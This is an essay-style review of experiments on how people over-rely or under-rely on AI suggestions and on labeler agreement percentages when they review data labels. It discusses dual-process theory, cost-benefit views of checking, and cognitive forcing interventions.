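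In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), people read a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Those who expected to discuss the message's topic later were persuaded more by six arguments than by two, and likability made no difference. Those who expected to discuss something else responded to likability instead. The model explains this with a "sufficiency principle": people put in only enough effort to feel as confident as the task requires. In later experiments that used consensus as the cue, readers who thought their task was unimportant examined the message closely only when it conflicted with the consensus. The Danube sentence could easily mislead such a reader, because its first two cities are right and a quick glance seems to confirm the 80%.

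*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) applies the heuristic approach to the credibility of digital media. It treats features of an interface as cues that trigger rules of thumb about what to believe. One is the bandwagon heuristic, the assumption that something is right or good because many others think so. Another is the machine heuristic, the assumption that a machine is more objective or accurate than a person. A screen that shows an AI's suggestion with the share of labelers who agree can trigger both, and so can a single figure such as "80% of AI models chose this."

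A reviewer probably starts by reading each sentence, choosing a label and then looking at the percentage. She notices that labels with a high percentage usually match her own, as they do in most datasets, so she makes it a rule to accept any label above 80%. Then she begins to look at the number first and to read the sentence only to confirm it. Because this almost never changes her answer, she eventually reads only the items below 80%. By then she can't find out that the rule is failing, because she no longer sees the wrong labels above 80%.

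### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking about the result.

Their three experiments used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could open a chatbot beside each problem. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale.

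In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without a chatbot answered 45.8% of the problems correctly. People with one answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, although they opened it on only about half of the problems. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it.

The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. The third paid some of them for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they were right. The table shows how often people who opened the chatbot followed its advice.

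| Experiment and condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit, no bonus | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

In every row except the last, people followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice, or slightly more often. So their problem was mostly poor discrimination between right and wrong advice, like Anna's in the earlier example. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow it.

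Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it in 73.2% of cases. Shaw and Nave count all of these as surrender, which probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first, and more than half of the unaided answers in the first experiment were wrong, so some participants would have made the same mistake without help. Unlike Schemmer and colleagues, Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before showing them the advice, so they cannot separate these cases from the ones where the advice changed the answer. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot changed people's answers.

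Shaw and Nave propose that AI now acts as a "System 3", a form of thinking outside the brain. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, see significant problems with that framework and prefer their own, "System 0". The experimental results don't depend on either name.

### Are there two kinds of thinking?

Critics of dual-process theory object that its two categories are too neat. Fast thinking is also supposed to be automatic, effortless and unconscious, but these features often do not occur together. A reviewer may choose the rule "accept above 80%" after careful thought, know that she is using it, and still apply it in half a second. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer have argued that intuitive and deliberate judgments both rest on rules and follow common principles. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) made a similar case against the two-process models of persuasion.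 They argued that cues and arguments are both evidence for a conclusion, and that experiments found differences between them largely because the cues were shorter and simpler than the arguments.

Evans and Stanovich, who defend dual-process theory, reply that speed and lack of awareness are typical of intuitive thinking but don't define it. They define deliberate thinking by its need for working memory, the limited capacity to hold and manipulate information in mind. This keeps the distinction between the two kinds of thinking but makes it harder to apply to a reviewer, because her speed no longer shows which kind she is using. If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, she should use evidence about the item as readily as the percentage when both are equally easy to take in.

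### Checking as a cost

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that over-reliance is a strategic choice, even if people don't make it consciously. Accepting a suggestion takes almost no effort, while checking it takes time and thought, which may be worthwhile only if the task matters or the evidence is easy to use. Explanations had failed to reduce over-reliance in many earlier experiments, and Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected this was because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

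In one experiment, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could find the error.

| Change | Effect on over-reliance |
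|---|---|
| A medium maze instead of an easy one, with only a suggestion | increased |
| A highlighted path in an easy or medium maze | no clear change |
| A highlighted path in a hard maze | decreased |
| A highlighted path instead of written directions ("left, up, right…") | decreased |
| A path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, in a hard maze | decreased to 0% |
| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | decreased |

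Written directions contained the same information as the highlighted path but worked no better than no explanation. In another experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

These results support the idea that effort matters, but some rest on little data. Only 15 people saw the blue path, and in the hard mazes participants typically encountered only three wrong suggestions each. The path was also a much better explanation than most AI systems can give, because it contained everything a person needed to decide whether the exit was right. An agreement percentage contains none of that information. Putting "80%" beside the Danube sentence doesn't make the sentence any faster to check, but it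 makes accepting the label seem safer.

Reviewers may also learn from each other whether checking is normal. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. The simulated users learn the truth about an answer only if they check it. Otherwise they get a vaguer signal that tends to make the AI look better than it is. The appeal of accepting an answer unchecked is:

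U = trust in the AI − cost of using it + s × π

Here π is the share of a user's neighbors who accepted an answer unchecked in the previous round, weighted by their influence, and s is how strongly π affects the user. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users chose to check 29% of the time when s was 0 and 0.2% of the time when s was 0.6. The AI's quality and the effort of checking were the same in both cases.

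Biswas then tried to revive checking from a starting rate of 4%, with s at 0.3. Reducing the effort of checking by three quarters raised the rate to only 12%, while weakening the influence of neighbors raised it to 17%. When users could see that others were checking, everyone eventually checked. The comparison gives visibility an advantage, because Biswas made the pull of visible checking more than three times as strong as that of visible unchecked use. With a weaker pull, checking recovered only partially.

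This seems to conflict with the maze experiments, where easier checking worked well, but those participants worked alone, so they had no colleagues to copy. Biswas's simulation also contains no human data, so it shows only what could happen under its assumptions. It still raises a question about agreement percentages, which show how many people chose a label but not how many examined the item. If reviewers take "80% chose this" to mean that 80% checked and agreed, each may feel that the item has already been checked.

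### When a simple rule is a good rule

Gigerenzer calls a rule ecologically rational when it suits the setting in which people use it. A well-known test of this idea compared ways of judging which of two German cities was larger. One rule used only the most reliable clue that separated the two cities, such as whether only one had a team in the top soccer league. It did about as well as statistical methods that combined every clue. Ignoring information can even be an advantage, because a method that weighs many clues may fit accidental patterns that don't hold for new cases.

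On this view, "consensus implies correctness" is often a sensible rule, as it was for the radiology questions in the study by Farajiamiri and colleagues. It fails on sentences like the ones about Prague and Reno, where most labelers share a mistaken belief. The reviewer reasons the same way in both cases, but the percentage is much weaker evidence of correctness in the second.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports experiments that deliberately supplied wrong advice. Participants got questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Without AI, they declined 36% of the questions in one experiment and 44% in another. When they could ask an AI whose answers were almost always wrong, these figures fell to 6% and 3%.

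Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was unreliable. But participants received no feedback and had little reason to expect such a bad adviser. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that several newer models often got most of the questions right, so people who followed the advice may have applied a rule that works with the chatbots they normally use. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be the best policy. In their first experiment, the chatbot was right only about half the time, yet people with access to it averaged roughly 51% correct, about five points more than those without it.

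Ecological rationality gives a reviewer a reason to follow the number in some settings, but she has to know which setting she is in. Unless she later learns which labels were wrong, she may keep using a rule that worked on an easy project after moving to one where it doesn't.

### How one cut-off causes both errors

Suppose the reviewer accepts every suggested label with at least 80% agreement and rejects the rest. She will then accept any wrong label that meets the cut-off and reject any right label below it. For example, she will over-rely on the Danube label, which has 80% agreement, and under-rely on the Reno label, which has 40%.

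Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. For example, suppose five labelers vote independently on each of 1,000 items from the earlier mixed dataset, in which one item in ten misleads most labelers. The system suggests the majority label. Only two labels are possible, so rejecting a suggestion means choosing the other.

| Reviewer accepts labels with | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected | Correct labels at the end |
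|---|---|---|---|
| at least 60% agreement (all of them) | 136 | 0 | 864 |
| at least 80% agreement | 59 | 198 | 744 |
| 100% agreement | 17 | 569 | 414 |

(The figures are rounded to whole labels.) The stricter reviewer accepts fewer wrong labels but ends up with a worse dataset. Labels with 60% agreement are right 72% of the time in this example, so replacing them all with the opposite label introduces more errors than it fixes. Treating a low percentage as a reason to check the item would make more sense. But even a reviewer who caught every wrong label below 80% would miss the 59 above it, about nine in ten of which are on misleading items.

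A cut-off that suits one project can work badly on another. In the earlier panel of a hundred labelers who are each right 70% of the time, a reviewer with an 80% cut-off would reject about 98% of the majority labels, nearly all of them correct.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would change a reviewer's behavior.

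| Change | Shortcut thinking | Cost and benefit | Ecological rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay for correct labels | more checking, but only if people notice a reason to doubt the number | more checking | no reason to check more where the number is already the best evidence |
| Easier verification | little change unless an error catches the eye | more checking, especially on hard items | more checking where it is now more accurate than the number |
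| A forced pause | fewer wrong labels accepted, because people have time to think | fewer wrong labels accepted, because accepting no longer saves time | better labels only if people know something the number doesn't reflect |
| A more reliable number | little change unless the number seems more trustworthy | less checking, once people notice | more acceptance, and rightly so |

Higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiment, as the cost-benefit explanation predicts. Payment also had some effect when Marcoccia and colleagues gave people 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. In the version closest to a labeling screen, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment raised accuracy from 7% to 14% and the share of declined questions from 1% to 7%. Paid participants without AI declined 39% of questions. The small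 effect doesn't count strongly against the cost-benefit explanation, because pay can motivate people to think harder but can't help them remember a detail they never noticed, such as a uniform.

Shaw and Nave found a larger improvement, but they introduced pay and feedback together. The pay may have made people more careful, or the feedback may have taught them that the chatbot was often wrong. A proponent of ecological rationality would expect feedback alone to help, and their experiment can't rule that out.

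Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the effect of easier verification most directly. Their comparison between highlighted paths and written directions is good evidence that effort matters, since both contained the same information. The result for the blue path is harder to interpret because the path made checking easier but also made the error hard to miss, so it could have worked by interrupting a mental shortcut.

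Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing, which includes forced pauses, reduced acceptance of both wrong and right suggestions. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people followed wrong advice 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% of the time without one. On the shortcut explanation, the limit should have raised that rate, since time pressure should have the opposite effect of a pause. Time pressure did make people worse at replacing wrong advice with the right answer, so having time to think may matter more for what people do after they reject a suggestion than for whether they reject it.

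None of these experiments tested what happens when the cue becomes more reliable. The AI was right about half the time in Shaw and Nave's experiments, 80% of the time in the mazes and almost never in the film questions, but the tasks differed too much for a fair comparison. If the cost-benefit explanation is right, a more reliable number could lead reviewers to check less and catch a smaller share of the wrong labels. The dataset could still improve, because there would be fewer wrong labels to catch.

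## Experiments on how people respond to agreement

A reviewer may be right to accept more labels at 90% agreement than at 60%, because labels with higher agreement are usually more likely to be correct. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that people treat the percentage as a better guide than it is. To test it, an experimenter needs to know how well the agreement on each item indicates correctness. The simplest approach is to make agreement unrelated to correctness and see whether people still follow it. Supporting Premise 3 also requires evidence that people accept wrong suggestions because agreement is high and reject right ones because it is low.

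### Labeling experiments at IBM

The experiment that most resembles the reviewer's job is in *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution*. Brachman, Ashktorab and colleagues recruited 144 workers on Mechanical Turk to settle conflicts between labelers. They had in mind a system in which an AI would help to find the items where the majority label was wrong, and in which a worker could settle a whole group of conflicts at once. (IBM researchers had tried something similar a year earlier with 156 workers, who could label a batch of items in one action.)

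Automation raised the workers' accuracy per unit of time. This measure is useful to a company that pays by the hour, but it can hide errors. A worker who settles 80 of 100 conflicts correctly in 20 minutes scores four per minute, and one who settles 90 correctly in 30 minutes scores three. The faster worker scores higher but leaves twice as many wrong labels in the dataset.

The workers used group automation about equally often whether it applied the labelers' choice or the AI's. Perhaps they saw the labelers' vote and the AI's label as interchangeable, or perhaps the two were about equally good. Brachman and colleagues also report that showing both labels may have reduced inappropriate reliance on automation. This seems plausible, since a worker who sees the AI and the labelers disagree has a reason to read the item. But these results concern automation in general and don't show whether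 workers trusted a 90% majority more than it deserved.

Another IBM experiment shows how people respond when an AI's suggestions improve. In *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues asked 54 workers to label short messages from a phone company's customers, choosing from 21 labels. For example, the right label for a message about calls that drop on the way to work was "network complaints". Some workers had no AI, some had a weak AI trained on 21 labeled messages, and the rest had a strong one trained on 221. Bars and percentages beside the labels showed the AI's confidence, not the result of a vote.

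| | Weak AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's top label was right | 44% | 59% |
| Workers chose the AI's top label | 45% | 64% |
| Right top labels that workers accepted | about 88% | about 90% |
| Wrong top labels that workers accepted | 11% | 26% |
| Workers' final accuracy | 79% | 78% |

(The figures for right top labels follow from the other rows.) Workers without an AI were right 72% of the time. Both AIs seemed to help, but only the weak AI's advantage was statistically significant. A 15-point improvement in the AI did not improve the workers' results any further.

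Desmond and colleagues conclude that the workers did not over-rely on the AI, because they often decided for themselves. The fourth row makes this hard to accept for the strong AI. When its top label was wrong, workers found the right label only about 60% of the time, compared with about 72% when the weak AI's top label was wrong. Unaided workers were also right about 72% of the time across all messages.

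The weak AI often showed high confidence in wrong labels. Desmond and colleagues suggest that this made workers suspicious, and that they questioned the strong AI less because its percentages were more moderate and its record was better. That would fit the cost-benefit explanation, in which people check less when a cue becomes more reliable. But the messages that the strong AI still mislabeled were probably harder, and workers might have chosen the same wrong labels without help. The experiment can't separate these possibilities because workers didn't give their own answers before seeing the AI's.

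### When agreement carries no information

An experiment on used-car prices tests premise 2 more directly, because it made agreement worthless. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues showed 240 people in Germany and Austria listings for used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. All participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had assessed every listing three times, once from the photos, once from specifications such as mileage and age, and once from both.

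Every participant received the combined verdict as the AI's advice, and half also saw the two partial verdicts. Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that, judged against the opinion of three car experts, the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. Agreement between the partial verdicts therefore did not indicate whether the advice was right.

| | Accepted when partial verdicts were hidden | Accepted when they were visible |
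|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agree, advice right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agree, advice wrong | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Verdicts disagree, advice right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagree, advice wrong | 53.8% | 53.3% |

Visible agreement raised acceptance of right advice by about 9 points and of wrong advice by 12.5. Visible disagreement changed each by less than a point. The difference between the effects of agreement and disagreement was significant (p < 0.001) and didn't depend on whether the advice was right. Haste is an unlikely explanation, because each listing stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds.

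This is good evidence that people take agreement as a sign of correctness without knowing whether it is one. It is weaker evidence that they are unreasonable, because they received no feedback and, in most settings, two assessments that agree are better evidence than two that don't. In Gigerenzer's view, the participants applied a sensible rule in a setting that the experimenters had designed to make it fail.

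They did have one reason for caution, because both partial verdicts came from an AI that could make the same mistake twice. People seem to make little use of information about whether sources are independent. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in which people could treat agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after learning that only independent support should count.

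Visible agreement also made participants more accurate. On the listings where the partial verdicts agreed, the share of correct decisions rose by 3.8 points, even though participants caught fewer of the AI's errors. The arithmetic is simple when there are only two labels. Suppose an AI is right on a share a of items, and a cue raises acceptance by d points for right and wrong suggestions alike. Then:

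change in accuracy = a × d − (1 − a) × d = (2a − 1) × d

If the AI is right 75% of the time and acceptance rises by 10 points, accuracy rises by 5 points. If the AI is right only 40% of the time, the same rise lowers accuracy by 2 points. A labeling team that measured only accuracy could easily conclude that a display helped reviewers judge the labels, when it had only made them accept more.

Accepting all of the AI's advice in this experiment would have produced 75% correct decisions, compared with 66.9% for the most accurate group, which saw both the partial verdicts and explanations. Participants rejected the AI's advice in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those rejections were mistakes.

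The figures for wrong advice rest on limited data. Each group made 240 judgments on listings where the partial verdicts agreed and the advice was wrong, but those listings covered only eight cars. Participants rejected the wrong advice 90 times when the verdicts were hidden and 60 times when they were visible. Mishra and colleagues don't test this drop separately. Across all wrong advice, including listings where the verdicts disagreed, rejections fell from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04). Showing partial verdicts raised overall accuracy by 2.2 points, a gain too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

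One result supports the explanation that people checked the content. Participants who couldn't see the partial verdicts still rejected more of the wrong advice when those verdicts disagreed (46.2%) than when they agreed (37.5%). They can't have been responding to the disagreement, so something in the listings may have looked suspicious to them. The difference could also be chance, since each percentage covers only eight cars.

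### Unanimous and divided panels of AIs

In most labeling projects, agreement carries some information. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied this situation in *More Isn't Always Better*. They had 260 Japanese-speaking crowd workers each judge 50 short profiles in one of three tasks. The workers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again.

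Participants answered alone, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a simple decision tree that was right on exactly 70% of the profiles. The participants' first answers were right on about 64%.

Average accuracy on the income task rose from 70.6% with one AI adviser to 73.7% with three, and median accuracy on the dating task rose from 64% to 68%. The number of AIs made no significant difference to accuracy on the reoffending task, and accuracy was not significantly higher with five AIs than with one on any task.

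The size of the majority had a much larger effect on behavior. A panel of five can vote 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, which a labeling screen would show as 100%, 80% or 60%. The table shows how often participants switched when their first answer differed from that of the majority or the single AI.

| Task | One AI | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
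| Dating | 43% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Confidence moved in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants' average confidence on the income task rose from 4.16 to 4.59 after a unanimous vote and fell from 3.79 to 3.17 after a 3–2 vote.

Much of this was reasonable, because unanimous panels were usually right. In the reoffending and dating tasks, people with three AIs became more accurate after seeing a unanimous vote. They did not improve on the income task, probably because their first answers on those profiles were already good.

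But unanimous panels were less reliable when they disagreed with the participant. On the income task, participants whose first answer differed from all five AIs switched 88% of the time and ended up right 56% of the time. The AIs were therefore right in at most about 68% of these cases, even assuming participants were wrong every time they kept their own answer. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a unanimous panel that disagreed with a person who was 64% accurate would have been right about 97% of the time. All five AIs had been trained on the same 500 profiles, which would explain the shared errors.

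Switching may still have been the better choice. But people who switch nearly nine times in ten seem to treat unanimity as close to proof, which is some evidence for premise 2 in a setting where agreement was informative.

RAIR (how often participants gave up a wrong first answer for the AI's right one) and RSR (how often they kept a right first answer against wrong advice) show what consensus did to discrimination. These are the results for panels of three:

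| Task | RAIR, 3–0 | RAIR, 2–1 | RSR, 3–0 | RSR, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

An RSR of 21% means that participants gave up a right answer 79% of the time when all three AIs were wrong. On the income task, they gave up a wrong answer 90% of the time when all three were right, so they switched only slightly more often when the advice was good. In the other two tasks, they switched a little more often when a unanimous panel was wrong than when it was right (58% against 54%, and 68% against 59%). These gaps are uncertain because unanimous panels were seldom wrong and participants varied a great deal. With split panels, the two switching rates were within about six points of each other. Like visible agreement in the used-car experiment, consensus changed how much people relied on the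 AIs but did little to help them tell right advice from wrong.

Tsuchiya and Baba did not decide which profiles would produce a unanimous vote, which weakens the comparison between unanimous and split votes. The AIs probably agreed on the easier profiles, and people may respond differently to those whatever the vote. The used-car experiment avoided this problem.

Participants also saw the AIs' predictions one after another, each with a short explanation, and had to count the votes themselves. A bare "80%" might persuade people less because it contains no arguments, or more because it is easier to take in.

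People may follow a majority because they think it knows better, or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with it. One participant wrote that repeated similar opinions "felt pressuring". Tsuchiya and Baba tested the effect of social pressure by giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone for another 88 people. These changes made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

They also checked whether participants' switching rates correlated with how much pressure they felt and how intelligent they thought the AI was. Only three of the 18 correlations for the ordinary panels were significant. Most people probably treated the majority as evidence. If so, an impersonal number on a labeling screen could have much the same effect.

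### When low agreement leads people to reject right answers

The same experiment provides evidence for the other half of premise 3. In the reoffending task, participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one 68% of the time when all five AIs supported it. When four of the five did (80% agreement), participants switched 35% of the time, about half as often. When three did, they switched 22% of the time.

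Tsuchiya and Baba describe a lone dissenter mainly as a benefit, because dissent reduces the pressure to conform. On the income task, participants whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong majority 20% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 51% of the time when one AI dissented. On the reoffending task, they kept it 58% of the time with a unanimous panel and 50% with one dissenter. Neither difference was statistically significant. When participants' first answers on the reoffending task differed from the majority's, their final answers were right in 67% of cases with a unanimous panel and 37% with one dissenter.

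In all three tasks, people were still more accurate after seeing the AI panel vote 4–1 than before. They were not more accurate after a 3–2 vote, which Tsuchiya and Baba attribute to confusion and too much conflicting information. A 3–2 vote is also weaker evidence, since a majority of one among AIs that are right 70% of the time is hardly better than a single AI's answer.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's recommendation. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a second opinion that disagreed lowered reliance on the AI whether or not the AI was right. This reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance, and the net effect depends on how accurate the AI is. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 items and disagreement lowers acceptance by 10 percentage points for both right and wrong labels, reviewers reject two more wrong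 labels and eight more right ones.

Experienced people seem less likely to rely on AIs too little or too much when the AIs agree. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports on quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI agents. Under-reliance occurred in 0.7% of the relevant cases when the AIs agreed and in 6.2% when they disagreed. The figures for over-reliance were 0.0% and 4.5%.

The zero probably has more to do with the questions than with the players' judgment. A quiz question has many possible wrong answers, so AIs that make unrelated mistakes will rarely agree on one. But when there are only two labels, any two voters who are wrong will agree.

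When the AIs disagreed, confident players under-relied in 24.6% of cases, compared with 1.7% for unsure players. Confident players may have taken the disagreement as a reason to dismiss all of the AIs, including one that was right.

### Agreement with one's own answer

In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback Is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) studied how people rely on a model when they don't know how accurate it is. Participants relied on the model more when it had agreed with them on cases where they felt confident.

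This is a reasonable test for someone who is usually right. In a task with two labels, if a reviewer is right with probability p, an AI is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on this share of items:

agreement = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)

A reviewer who is 90% accurate would agree with a 90% accurate AI on 82% of items and with a 60% accurate AI on 58%, a difference she would notice fairly soon. A reviewer who is 60% accurate would agree with the better AI on 58% of items and with the worse one on 52%. Over 50 items, she would agree with the better AI 29 times and the worse one 26 times, which is too small a difference for her to tell them apart. Relying on cases where she feels confident helps only if her confidence is justified.

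Shared mistakes make agreement a worse test of an AI's accuracy. A reviewer who believes that Prague lies on the Danube will think well of an AI that says the same, and an AI that gives the correct river will seem unreliable to her. An AI that makes exactly her mistakes will agree with her on every item, however many they both get wrong.

The quiz tournaments suggest that this kind of confirmation can have a strong effect. In 31 of the cases in *AI, Take the Wheel* where under-reliance was possible, an AI had confirmed the players' own answer, presumably because one AI had backed their wrong answer while another had the right one. Players under-relied in 64.5% of these cases, compared with 2.0% of those where the AIs' answers conflicted with their own. The difference is very large, though the number of cases is small.

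A reviewer who starts to trust high percentages because they usually match her own labels is relying on the same test. The matches show that she and the other labelers judge these items alike, which is a reason to trust the percentage if she is a good labeler. But she learns little from them about items on which she would make the same mistake as everyone else, and she can't sense which items those are.

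### Why disagreement has different effects

Visible disagreement had no effect in the used-car experiment, but it lowered reliance in the work on second opinions and appeared to do so in the work on AI panels. These results conflict partly because the studies made different comparisons. Mishra and colleagues compared people who could see the partial verdicts with people who couldn't, whereas Tsuchiya and Baba compared split panels with unanimous ones.

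People who could see the partial verdicts on used cars accepted right advice 80.0% of the time when the verdicts agreed and 69.4% when they disagreed. For wrong advice, the figures were 75.0% and 53.3%. Comparison with the group that couldn't see the verdicts shows that most of this gap came from agreement raising acceptance rather than from disagreement lowering it.

The panel experiment had no group that judged the same profiles without seeing the votes, but the people with a single AI provide a rough baseline. People with three unanimous AIs switched 20 to 30 percentage points more often than that baseline, depending on the task, while people with a 2–1 panel switched only 5 to 10 points less often. These differences are approximate because the baseline mixes easy and hard profiles. Still, both experiments suggest that agreement raises acceptance more than disagreement lowers it.

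The remaining difference may depend on who has to settle the conflict. A second opinion that contradicts an AI leaves the user with two competing answers. In the used-car experiment, the AI had considered the photos and the specifications together before giving its advice, so participants could assume it had dealt with any conflict between them. In addition, one of the two partial verdicts always supported the advice.

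Participants may not have known how to interpret the disagreement either. Nobody told them that it was a warning, and in this experiment it wasn't. The verdicts based on photos tended to favor "reasonable", so disagreement with the verdicts based on specifications may have seemed routine. Each written explanation gave reasons for one verdict but didn't cover why the other differed. Some participants may also have ignored the partial verdicts, since Mishra and colleagues did not record whether people looked at them.

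Disagreement may be more useful when people can see what it is about. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that inconsistencies within a single AI explanation lowered reliance specifically on wrong answers. But it also cites Reingold and colleagues (2024), who found that adding each model's reasons to a plain signal of disagreement could increase over-reliance.

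A labeling screen can resemble either situation. If it shows only that three labelers chose "accurate" and two chose "inaccurate", the reviewer has to settle the conflict, and she may well reject the majority label. If the screen shows an AI suggestion of "accurate" with the note "60% chose this", she may assume that the suggestion already accounts for the split, even if the AI was not given the votes.

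Mishra and colleagues suggest showing partial verdicts only when they disagree, which would remove the boost that visible agreement gives to wrong advice. On a labeling screen, this would mean showing only low percentages. But reviewers would probably soon learn that a missing number means agreement.

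## What checking the content means and what prompts it

Checking the content of an item takes four steps:

1. Read the whole item.
2. Form a judgment about which label fits.
3. Look for evidence for and against the suggested label, in the item or elsewhere.
4. Accept or reject the label because of that evidence.

A reviewer who checks the Danube sentence doubts that "Prague" belongs there, finds the city on a map and changes the label. She will probably judge the Reno sentence "inaccurate", as most people do, and she will learn that the suggested label is right only by checking the map. The third step therefore has to cover evidence on both sides.

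Checking can therefore end in acceptance. It can also go wrong, since she may misread the map or not have one. Checking doesn't require her to answer before she sees the suggestion, although several experiments use that order to make the second step more likely.

### What checking is easily mistaken for

A reviewer can spend a minute wondering whether 80% is high enough without thinking about Prague, so time spent doesn't show that someone checked the content. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to review figures that an AI had supposedly read from company tables of greenhouse gas emissions. They spent 55 seconds on average both on the figures they judged correctly and on those they misjudged. The total time a person took had almost no correlation with accuracy (r < 0.04), although slower people were more accurate in a model that also included age, attitudes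 to AI and other factors.

Reading the AI's explanation isn't checking either. Suppose the AI adds that the Danube "passes through several capitals, among them Vienna, Budapest and Prague". A reviewer who accepts the label after reading this has read the same claim twice. The explanation hasn't made the label easier to verify, a weakness that Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected in earlier explanations.

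People can also report that they were careful when they weren't. A reviewer may tick "I have reviewed this item" without reading it, or she may sincerely believe she was thorough. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians, most of them still medical students, were asked to mark every symptom, drug and procedure in patients' notes. Most of the clinicians received notes in which a system had already marked about three quarters of these mentions. These clinicians took less initiative in adding mentions the system had missed, but in exit surveys they thought they had been thorough and didn't report any such change.

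Only three clinicians worked without suggestions, so the comparison rests on little data. But it suggests a loss of engagement that a record of accepted and rejected labels can't show. When the system misses a mention, there is no suggestion to accept, and a person can find the mention only by reading the whole note, which is the first step.

### Making people answer first, wait or ask

Doctors have long used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt hasty diagnoses, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Drawing on dual-process theory, they assumed that people rarely examine each suggestion and instead form a general rule about when to follow the AI.

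They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals. For each meal, participants had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavor. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognize that ingredient and suggested removing another.

Some participants had no AI. Others saw its suggestion at once, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the match in flavor. The remaining conditions each added a forcing step:

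- **Answer first:** participants made their choice alone, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- **Wait:** participants looked at the meal for 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- **Ask:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
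|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Whole choice right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Whole choice right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| AI's wrong ingredient removed | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI's whole wrong choice adopted | – | 30% | 26% |

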